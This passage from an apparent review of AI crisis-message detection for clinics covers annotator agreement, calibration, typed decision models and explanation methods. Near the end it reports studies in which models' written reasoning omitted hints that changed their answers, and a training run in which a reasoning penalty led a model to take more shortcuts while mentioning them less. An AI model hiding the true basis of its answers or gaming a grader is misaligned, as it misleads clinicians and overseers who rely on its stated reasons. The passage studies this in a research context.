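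Unlike Basu and colleagues' study of Medicaid patients' messages, neither of these two studies compared the filter or the prompted model with a small classifier.

### Disagreement among experts

A model's score also depends on whose labels it has to match. Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

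A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two clinicians in Nelson and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.99, another sign that the messages were easy to classify.

Agreement was much lower on messages from more varied sources. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues asked four people with expertise in psychology, mental health practice or lived experience to label 206 messages from public datasets. They could choose "no crisis" or one of six categories: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, an anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. One pair agreed on 67.5% of messages. They would have agreed on 23.4% by chance, so their kappa was (0.675 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.234), or 0.58. The average kappa over all pairs was 0.55.

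The experts disagreed mostly about where a crisis begins. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. For risk-taking, this happened 36% of the time. The experts rarely confused the other categories, including suicidal thoughts. A clinic that wants to flag anxiety crises therefore has to choose its own definition first, because no model can match labels that the experts disagree on.

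GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts more than they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.645, compared with 0.631 for GPT-5 nano and 0.581 for Llama 4 Scout. This suggests that a small generative model from 2024 can label such messages about as consistently as another expert would. It doesn't show that GPT-4o mini judges crises better than an expert does, because each expert has some unusual habits, and a rater who sticks to the most common reading will tend to agree with all of them.

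Human raters disagreed in the studies that measured their agreement. The two annotators of *StudyTypeTeller* had a kappa of 0.55 in their first round and 0.71 in the second, which used improved guidelines. Wang and colleagues showed three specialist nurses 20 photographs of wounds. All three nurses chose the same stage in 65% of cases and the same main dressing in 25%.

An encoder learns its annotators' habits, which usually raises its test score because the same people labelled the test data. Some of its lead over a prompted model may therefore disappear when different experts label the test data. That isn't a drawback for a cancer registry, whose own coders set the standard, but it is more of a concern for a crisis detector, because a habit of the annotators could be a mistake about patients.

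Model-labelled data can also give a misleading picture of how common crises are. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label another 2,044 messages, and no experts checked the results. The model classified 60% of the messages as containing no crisis, and the paper describes this distribution as mirroring the real world. But Swaminathan and colleagues found crises in only 0.55% of messages on a telehealth service.

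*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then used this benchmark to compare 12 generative models, six general and six specialised in mental health or medicine. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate at naming the type of crisis, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the test used the messages that GPT-4o mini had labelled, that model was scored against its own labels. GPT-5.1 did best on a separate test of suicide risk severity, which used labels from another source.

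Xiong and colleagues also found that most models often labelled violent thoughts as "no crisis". That would be a dangerous mistake, but GPT-4o mini labelled only 21 of the 2,044 messages in the set as violent thoughts, so the finding may rest on very few cases.

The mental health models did worse than the general ones at recognising crises, judging their severity and deciding when to call for help. This is weak evidence against specialised models, because several of the mental health models had been fine-tuned to hold supportive conversations, which is a different skill from sorting messages. The benchmark also included no encoder trained on crisis labels. Size mattered too, with the medical model Meditron3 doing much better at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

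### From labels to patients

Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that a system identifies the people who are in danger. Experts who label a message judge only its text, and a patient may hide a plan or write something alarming without being at risk. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected crises only slightly better than chance.

One alternative is to predict risk from a patient's medical history instead of interpreting a single message. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* tested this on the clinical notes of US veterans. Without fine-tuning, pretrained language models matched or beat simple word counts in several settings. The researchers present these results as a first baseline and expect fine-tuning to improve them.

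Lei, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection*, trained a system on recordings of 1,223 adolescents in structured interviews, using a speech encoder for the sound of the voice and a generative model for the words. They then tested it in a more natural setting, on 460 other adolescents who had recorded themselves with a phone app. It worked best when the adolescents introduced themselves. The study used speech instead of messages, and its purpose was to check whether such screening is feasible.

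None of the comparisons in this section followed patients to see whether a better classifier led to better care. To find out, a clinic could use the detector for only some patients, then compare how quickly staff reached people in crisis and how many came to harm in each group. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would need very many patients to detect a difference in it, but a difference in response time would show up much sooner.

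## Tests of confidence scores

A confidence score lets a clinic choose its own balance between missed crises and false alarms. It also lets the clinic send doubtful messages to a nurse while the software handles the rest. Most of the comparisons so far covered only the models' verdicts, apart from the tests of recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Where scores come from

A score can come from a classifier's probabilities, from a generative model's token probabilities, or from asking the generative model to state its confidence in words or as a number.

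Commercial interfaces restrict access to token probabilities. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, report that for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, OpenAI returns the probabilities of at most five tokens at each position, and none if the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic doesn't return any. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, got token probabilities from only two of their nine models. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, got them from GPT-4.1 mini, one of the other seven, so access may also depend on how the user reaches the model. A clinic that runs an open model itself can read all the token probabilities. Stated confidence is available from any model that writes text.

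Token probabilities from chat models tend to be too extreme. GPT-4's calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after OpenAI trained it for chat, according to OpenAI figures that Denney and DiGiuseppe cite. Buyers can rarely look up such figures for newer models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

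### Measuring and correcting calibration

As a formula, the expected calibration error (ECE) described earlier is:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total, accuracy_b is the share of the band's answers that are correct, and confidence_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model labels 100 messages:

| Confidence band | Messages | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
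|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 (55%) | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 43 (86%) | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.09. The model is overconfident because its accuracy is below its confidence in every band.

A confidence score can have a low ECE without being useful. This model is right 75 times out of 100. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be zero, but a nurse couldn't use the scores to tell which answers to check. The ECE also changes with the choice of bands and tends to be too high in small samples, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

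The usual correction is temperature scaling. It converts a probability p to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), divides them by a number T, and converts the result back:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled examples. A T above one pulls every score towards 0.5. With T at 2.7, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85, and with T at 9 it becomes 0.62. A score of 0.5 doesn't change, and neither does the order of the scores, so a system with its threshold at 0.5 flags the same messages as before.

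For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct a classifier that trained on too many crises. In the earlier example, the odds of a crisis were about 100 times too high for every message, so the scores need to be shifted as well as scaled. Platt scaling does both by replacing z/T with az + b and fitting a and b. Dividing the odds by 100 corresponds to a b of about −4.6.

### Scores with only a few values

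Neither correction can separate two messages that have the same score. Suppose a prompted model states only four probabilities of a crisis: 0.95 for 300 of the clinic's 100,000 daily messages, 0.8 for 900, 0.2 for 6,000 and 0.05 for the other 92,800. Depending on the threshold, the clinic can flag 300 messages, 1,200, 7,200 or all of them. If its nurses have time to read 3,000, no threshold will produce that number. Recalibration might turn 0.2 into 0.03, but it would change all 6,000 scores the same way, so the clinic would still have the same four choices.

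In June 2026, Sun and colleagues measured how common this problem is. They asked nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, yes/no questions from three public datasets, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they counted the confidence thresholds an operator could use to decide which answers to pass to a person. The models' stated confidence allowed between 1 and 13 thresholds, with a median of six. In the median combination, 58% of the answers had the same confidence level. GPT-5 nano gave the same confidence every time. The stronger models still ranked cases well, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

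This count slightly understates the number of thresholds available to a clinic. It treats a "yes" at 90% and a "no" at 90% as the same level, because the operator in the study accepts any confident answer. In one case, this reduced GPT-4o mini's four probabilities to two levels. A clinic that only wants to flag likely crises would treat the two answers separately and have all four thresholds. However, about two-thirds of the cases in the study were positive, and where true cases are rare, an even larger share of messages might get the same score.

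Asking for more digits doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues requested confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six of their tests. Asking ten narrower questions about each text and combining the answers with a logistic regression trained on labelled examples raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228. But this method takes ten calls per text, and it ranked cases better than the single stated score in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Asking the original question in ten different wordings beat the single score in 9, mostly with weaker models.

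Token probabilities gave 24 to 91 levels from a single call, although most scores were above 0.99. Temperature scaling would give no new thresholds to a clinic that stores the exact scores. It appeared to make the scores more usable only because the study rounded them to four decimals and tried a fixed list of thresholds.

### Calibration of content moderators

Safety-Flag, from September 2026, tests calibration on a task close to crisis detection. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets and had each model decide whether to flag each item. Roughly half of the items were harmful. The table shows the results for the five models in the main ranking, with token probabilities as the scores.

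| Model | False-positive rate | Recall | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 45.9% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 92.5% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 73.9% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 89.8% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 0.035 |
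| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 92.3% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 0.118 |

Llama looks almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items (calibration error 0.030) and very poorly calibrated on harmless ones (0.730) because it flags nearly everything as harmful, with an average confidence of about 0.9. Its accuracy is close to that confidence on the harmful items, at 92%, but is only 15% on the harmless ones.

The share of harmful items therefore strongly affects the overall ECE. If the same gaps held at a clinic where 99.5% of messages are harmless, Llama's ECE would be about 0.73 instead of 0.368. OLMo's would be about 0.06, which would look excellent even though the model misses more than half of the harmful items. A clinic should measure calibration separately for real crises, or at least check recall before accepting a low ECE.

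Temperature scaling cut the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original value, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. It did not change which items were flagged, so Llama still flags 85% of harmless items. Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the balance of errors. That is true at a threshold of 0.5, but a clinic could also raise Llama's threshold, though the benefit would depend on how well its scores rank the items.

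Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model in the ranking (0.189 against 0.368 for Llama), but worse at identifying the model's errors. Hu also tested four guard models. Their average ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, compared with 0.205 for the general models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed a third. The training data for two of the guard models overlaps with the test, which makes their results look better than they should. All five models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

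### Typed decision models

 

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, the typed decision model that Šuppa and Kopčan tested. The user sends a text with one or more questions, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. It accepts three kinds of question: a choice among up to 255 options, a rating on a scale with 2 to 10 described levels, and a yes/no question. For example, a clinic could send a message, ask whether it signals a suicide risk, and get back a probability such as 0.06.

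TypeSafe says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to give calibrated probabilities. It hasn't published the model's architecture, training data or reward, so outsiders can test the probabilities but can't check how they arise. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release and found no evidence that the format itself gives more accurate answers than reading label probabilities from a comparable ordinary model. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost.

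### Independent tests of Jev

Three studies measured Jev's calibration on very different material. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent it 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for under $10. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, had it assess whether patients' records met the conditions for joining a trial. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared its scores for search results with human assessors' judgments.

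| Questions | Jev's ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between options, 22 datasets | 0.028 | Deußer and colleagues |
| Single yes/no question, 8 datasets | 0.052 | Deußer and colleagues |
| Many yes/no questions about one text | 0.168 | Deußer and colleagues |
| Clinical trial conditions, 3 datasets | 0.034–0.097 | He and colleagues |
| Relevance of search results | 0.211 | Zhuang and colleagues |

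Jev's ECE averaged 0.074 over the 33 datasets where Deußer and colleagues could compare the models. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, averaged 0.075, and Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller open model, averaged 0.184. Good calibration therefore doesn't require a typed decision model, at least for a user who can read an open model's token probabilities.

The kind of question matters more. On single yes/no questions, Jev's probabilities were slightly too low. When a request contained many yes/no questions about rare labels, they were far too high. Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, while the true share was 0.041. Its ranking was still good, so better thresholds recovered much of the loss. On a set of unfair contract terms, tuning thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. A clinic that asks about suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis in one request will probably need a separate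 threshold for each.

Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated seven political science studies, using human coders' labels as the standard. Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks where they asked each question once. In a comparison of political parties, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's. But on a task about types of terrorist attack, Luna was better calibrated than Jev when it wrote out its probabilities. Qwen3.8-27B did better than Jev on the four tasks that compared pairs of texts and worse on three of the four labelling tasks.

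The search study gave the worst results. Only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant according to the assessors, and none of the seven models in the study was calibrated as delivered. Platt scaling, fitted on 2,257 pairs of queries and passages from 2019, cut Jev's ECE on the 2021 test from 0.211 to 0.100. The same correction raised Jev's average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206 on four collections from other fields. A clinic therefore needs to check a correction fitted at another clinic on its own messages before using it.

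The clinical trial study is closest to a sensitive deployment. When Jev answered all the questions about a record together, 20 of the 196 answers it gave a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong on one dataset, 20 of 172 on another and 19 of 560 on the third. A calibrated model should get at most about 10% of such answers wrong, so the 12% error rate on the second dataset shows clear overconfidence, though the sample is small.

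He and colleagues also let the models answer that the record contained too little information. On one dataset, Jev chose this option in 56% of the cases where it was the correct answer, while Qwen Flash, a commercial generative model, did so in 10%. The gap was smaller on the other two datasets. Choosing this option differs from giving a low confidence score. A model can give this answer with high confidence when, for example, a record doesn't mention how long a symptom lasted, and a reviewer then knows what to look for.

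Jev's scores are also coarse, because it rounds them to two decimals. Tang and Zheng cite a study of crash reports in which Jev never gave a probability below 0.01 in 2.4 million answers. If it behaved the same way at the clinic, the threshold of 0.0099 derived earlier would flag every message. Zhuang and colleagues did get scores of exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of 2,786 pairs, but 158 of those scores were wrong.

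### Consistency between related questions

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give inconsistent probabilities for a single message. If it gives "this is a crisis" a probability of 0.7, it should give "this is not a crisis" 0.3. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for this consistency on 160 items, each with three possible labels, by asking about every label and its negation.

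The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should sum to one. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, while Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.293 with token probabilities and 0.122 with stated probabilities. With token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, so a clinic's result could depend on which of the two it asked about. Jev answered "yes" to both in 31 pairs, mostly where it was unsure.

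Jev did worse when Li and colleagues checked whether its probabilities for all three labels summed to one. They should, because exactly one label applies, but the sum averaged 1.14. The probability Jev gave a label in a yes/no question also differed by 0.09 on average from the probability it gave the same label in a choice question. A clinic that tunes its threshold on yes/no questions would have to tune it again if it switched to choice questions.

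### Overconfidence in fine-tuned encoders

An encoder's scores are easy to get but not automatically trustworthy. On the 2021 search test, two fine-tuned encoders, MiniLM-L6 and bge-reranker-v2-m3, had ECEs of 0.503 and 0.291, both worse than Jev's. Platt scaling reduced them to 0.108 and 0.121. Developers train such encoders to rank results, which probably makes their raw scores worse as probabilities than an ordinary classifier's.

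Ordinary fine-tuning also encourages overconfidence. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches one, so even a model that labels every training message correctly can lower its loss by assigning those labels higher probabilities. But the effect varies. Tang and Zheng describe one study in which fine-tuned encoders had a slightly lower ECE than an open typed decision model.

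The clinic can correct its encoder's confidence scores with the 20,000 random messages it would already label to measure recall. These include about 100 crises, in their natural proportion. The clinic could fit Platt scaling on half of the messages and check the result on the other half, although having only about 50 crises in each half would leave the upper end of the scale uncertain.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

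In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and leaves the remaining cases unanswered. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. The method works only if the model's errors are concentrated among its less confident answers. This depends on how the answers rank by confidence, so temperature scaling does not affect it.

In Safety-Flag, passing on the less confident half of the items cut Gemma's error rate from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, even though it had the lowest ECE in the ranking. Deußer and colleagues found a larger benefit in sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types, where Jev was 79.7% accurate overall and 96.3% accurate on its more confident half. Qwen3.8-27B was 94.5% accurate on its own more confident half.

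Coverage of 50% would be unworkable for the clinic because its nurses would have to read 50,000 messages a day, which would take 1,667 hours at two minutes each. Real traffic contains far more obviously harmless messages than these test sets, so the clinic could probably operate at much higher coverage, but none of these studies measured that.

Another model could read the doubtful cases instead, but it may make the same mistakes. Tang and Zheng cite a study of graded answers in which other language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors.

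The most dangerous errors are crisis messages that the model labels harmless with high confidence, because nobody reads them. Checking a random sample is a slow way to find them. In the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the clinic misses 50 crises among 98,555 unflagged messages. A nurse who read 1,000 of those messages at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding any of the missed crises. Reading the messages just below the threshold should find more, but not the crises with the lowest scores.

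## Tests of explanations

A nurse who reads a message because it scored 0.047 can't tell from the score what in the message raised it. Only some small classifiers are interpretable, although developers often prefer small classifiers in the belief that they are interpretable and large generative models are opaque. A person can read a logistic regression on word counts directly, but developers have to estimate which words moved an encoder's score, and many of the methods they use also work on generative models. A generative model can also write a reason for its verdict, which is easy to read but may have little to do with how the model reached the verdict.

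### Models simple enough to read

Logistic regression gives every word in its vocabulary a weight. To score a message, it adds the weights of the words in it to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the classifier scores the earlier example, "I'm tired of being alive and nobody calls me back", with a constant of −6 and weights of 0.9 for "tired", 1.8 for "alive", 0.9 for "nobody", −0.4 for "calls", −0.2 for "back" and zero for the rest. The total is −3, which gives a probability of 0.047. These numbers are a complete explanation because they are the whole calculation. "Alive" multiplies the predicted odds of a crisis by e^1.8, or about six. Without it, the probability would be 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01.

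A clinician can also spot some mistakes in advance by reading the list of weights, such as that "so glad to be alive after the operation" would get the same 1.8 for "alive". But a real vocabulary has thousands of words, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites research that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Few people could therefore use the list to predict how the model will score the next thousand messages, even though anyone can check how it scored a single one.

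A person can't read an encoder's parameters to see how it classified even one message. ModernBERT-large has 395 million parameters, which would take twelve and a half years to read at one per second, and no single parameter stands for a word. Its linear head is as simple as a logistic regression, but the head's inputs are 1,024 unnamed numbers.

### Estimating which words mattered

Attribution methods give each word a number for its effect on the score. The simplest is deletion. The developer scores the whole message, removes one word, scores the rest and records the drop, then puts the word back and removes the next. The example message has ten words, so this takes eleven runs. An encoder that gives it 0.047 might produce these results:

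| Word removed | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| "tired" | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| "alive" | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| "nobody" | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| "back" | 0.049 | −0.002 |

The drops for "tired" and "alive" add up to 0.067, which is more than the whole score. That can happen because the encoder reacts to the two words together, so removing either one destroys most of the signal. A list with one number per word can't show this interaction. Deletion also leaves broken text such as "I'm of being alive", so part of a drop may come from the bad grammar.

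LIME, a popular alternative, removes many random sets of words and fits a small linear model to the resulting scores. Integrated gradients instead uses the model's internal values. It starts from a blank input, such as vectors of zeros, and moves in m small steps to the vectors of the real message. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as a word's vector changes. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give the formula as:

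importance of word i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ gradient_i at b + (k/m)(x − b)

In the sum, k counts the steps from 1 to m, x is the real message and b is the blank one. Bastings and colleagues used 100 or 1,000 steps, so this method takes far more computation than eleven deletions. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 8 of the 15 practitioners interviewed had used methods based on SHAP, which compares a prediction with an average one and divides the difference among the words. Seven had used LIME and six gradient methods.

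### Whether attribution methods agree

Different explanation methods can give very different results for the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues show a film review that BERT classified by sentiment. Of four common methods, one ranked the word "eastwood" highest in importance, another ranked it in the middle, and two ranked it lowest. A developer could not tell from these rankings whether the classifier was relying on actors' names.

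*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5. It points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to agree. It also cites a proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so better software won't entirely remove the problem.

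To find out which method to believe, researchers test faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two common measures for an explanation that picks out a set of words:

comprehensiveness = score of the full text − score without the chosen words

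sufficiency = score of the full text − score of the chosen words alone

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Suppose one method picks "tired" and "alive" from the example message and another picks "alive" and "nobody":

| Chosen words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score of them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tired", "alive" | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
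| "alive", "nobody" | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.015 |

The first pair does better on comprehensiveness and the second on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and argue that the right measure depends on what people are supposed to learn from the explanation. If a patient asks what change would have kept the message from being flagged, comprehensiveness is more relevant. Removing the first pair brings the score below 0.01, while removing the second doesn't.

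Bastings and colleagues tested explanation methods on classifiers whose deciding words they already knew. They inserted made-up words into some training texts and let those words determine the label. On new texts containing the inserted words, BERT was at least 99.7% accurate, while a BERT trained on the original data was right half the time. The inserted words must therefore have determined the first model's predictions, and a faithful explanation method should rank them first. Some of the most popular settings did poorly even with a single inserted word, while a method that earlier researchers had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT. Small details, such as the choice of blank input, could change a method's performance. A clinic could run this test on a copy of its own classifier, though real signs of a crisis are spread over a phrase and are probably harder to find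 than one odd word.

LIME seems to do poorly in large part because removing words leaves broken text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model replace words with fluent alternatives instead. On short film reviews, this scored 0.681 on a ranking measure where guessing gets 0.5, and integrated gradients scored 0.665. The paper reports a 34% improvement over ordinary LIME, so LIME scored only about 0.51. Heat maps of attention weights are not a good substitute either. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), methods that used attention alone scored notably lower on comprehensiveness than the others.

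Attribution may be more useful for finding the shortcuts a classifier relies on in general than for explaining a single prediction. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for shortcuts that BERT and RoBERTa had learned from MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, and removed each suspected shortcut to see whether the predicted probabilities changed. When it removed overlaps of more than two words between the sentences, the predicted probability that the first sentence implied the second fell by an average of 15 percentage points. The test confirmed six of the ten suspected shortcuts in both models. A crisis detector could learn similar shortcuts, such as relying on a phrase from one clinician's message template.

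These tests also apply to large models. Deletion works on any model that returns a score, including a typed decision model, and integrated gradients works on any open generative model. Full access to a large model also allows tests that go beyond changing words. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, located a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to gender. They removed each case's component along that direction, added back different amounts and recorded how the decision changed. In four simulated tasks, including medical diagnosis, decisions depended substantially on protected attributes even where changing the words of the input had little effect. A clinic that reaches a commercial model over the internet can't run this test and may not even get token probabilities, so which tests it can run depends more on its access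 to the model than on the model's size.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand, rather than explanations added to ones they can't. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

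An explanation can also predict a model's verdicts well while relying on different factors from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

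Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. Three rules about age and the number of past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistyped 1% of inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one error.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) adds that many explanations fit the same decision, so a company can pick the one that suits it without anyone noticing. This is a serious problem if the explanation is meant for a patient who disputes a decision. A later section covers patients' legal rights.

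Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that doctors' explanations don't describe what happened in their brains either, yet patients and colleagues rely on them. Simplified models are useful throughout science, though literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input, which is a practical kind of understanding.

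Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong seems too strong. The statement "Removing 'alive' lowers the score by 0.032" is exactly true of the encoder in the example, and it misleads only someone who takes it as a full explanation of the verdict. The point about choosing convenient explanations is harder to answer, although a clinic could partly address it by committing to a method and its settings before any dispute.

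The claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. Messages are different because a word count ignores order and can't distinguish "tired of being alive" from "tired, but happy to be alive" without added features for phrases. The earlier results are mixed. Logistic regression worked well in Swaminathan and colleagues' crisis detector, but on Shifa and colleagues' patient messages it judged urgency much less accurately than a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Training a logistic regression takes minutes, so a clinic with labeled messages can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a readable model before it considers an encoder.

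### Reasons written by the model

For the example message, a generative model might write, "The patient describes being tired of being alive, which the policy counts as a passive wish to die." This apparent explanation is more text from the same process that produced the label. If the prompt asks for the label first, the reason can't have influenced it, because each token depends only on earlier ones. Even when the reasoning comes first, the label may already be determined, as Na argued about guard models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments on models' internal values in which reasoning models' answers were fixed early, but the models kept producing reasoning.

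Researchers usually test written reasoning with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as the user's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

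Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers that changed with the hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This share depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It averaged 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion. These rates are approximate because Young found that three ways of judging the same texts gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

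A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Many products show only the final answer, so a nurse would often see the less informative text.

Exam questions with planted hints differ from patients' messages, but medical records can contain similar cues. A referral might include a colleague's remark that the patient "always exaggerates". ChatGPT Health stopped showing its crisis message when testers added normal clinical findings. An explanation based only on the patient's words would have hidden the cause.

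### Training that changes the reasons

Rewarding a model for giving good written reasons can make those reasons less accurate about what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

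If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and its reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end. Still, a clinic that fine-tunes a model should be wary of penalising reasons that look bad to reviewers, such as "flagged because the patient has complained before", because the model might keep acting on them and stop writing them down.

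### The same verdict for different reasons

A model's reason can also change from one run to the next while its verdict stays the same. In *The Stability Trap*, a January 2026 study from the software company Workday, Shergadwala had four models check whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model. Each judged 320 texts 90 times at a temperature of zero and had to write its justification before its verdict.

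On average, the verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. To measure how stable the reasons were, Shergadwala extracted the main point of each justification, grouped the matching points and calculated the share in the largest group.

| Instruction checked | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| At most 200 words | 19% |
| Vision statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Tone is constructive | 71% |
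| At least two project examples | 96% |
| Contains a specific phrase about growth | 99% |

A model checking a text against a 200-word limit might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. The verdict is the same both times, but at most one of the counts is right. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code, which counts correctly every time.

The lower figures for style are less worrying than they look. The grouping was so strict that it probably counted some rewordings of the same point as different reasons. A text can also have several valid reasons for one verdict. One run might cite "tired of being alive" and another "nobody calls me back", and both would be relevant. But a clinic that has to defend a decision should save the reason from the original run, because asking the model again may produce a different one.

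### Checking a reason against the rule

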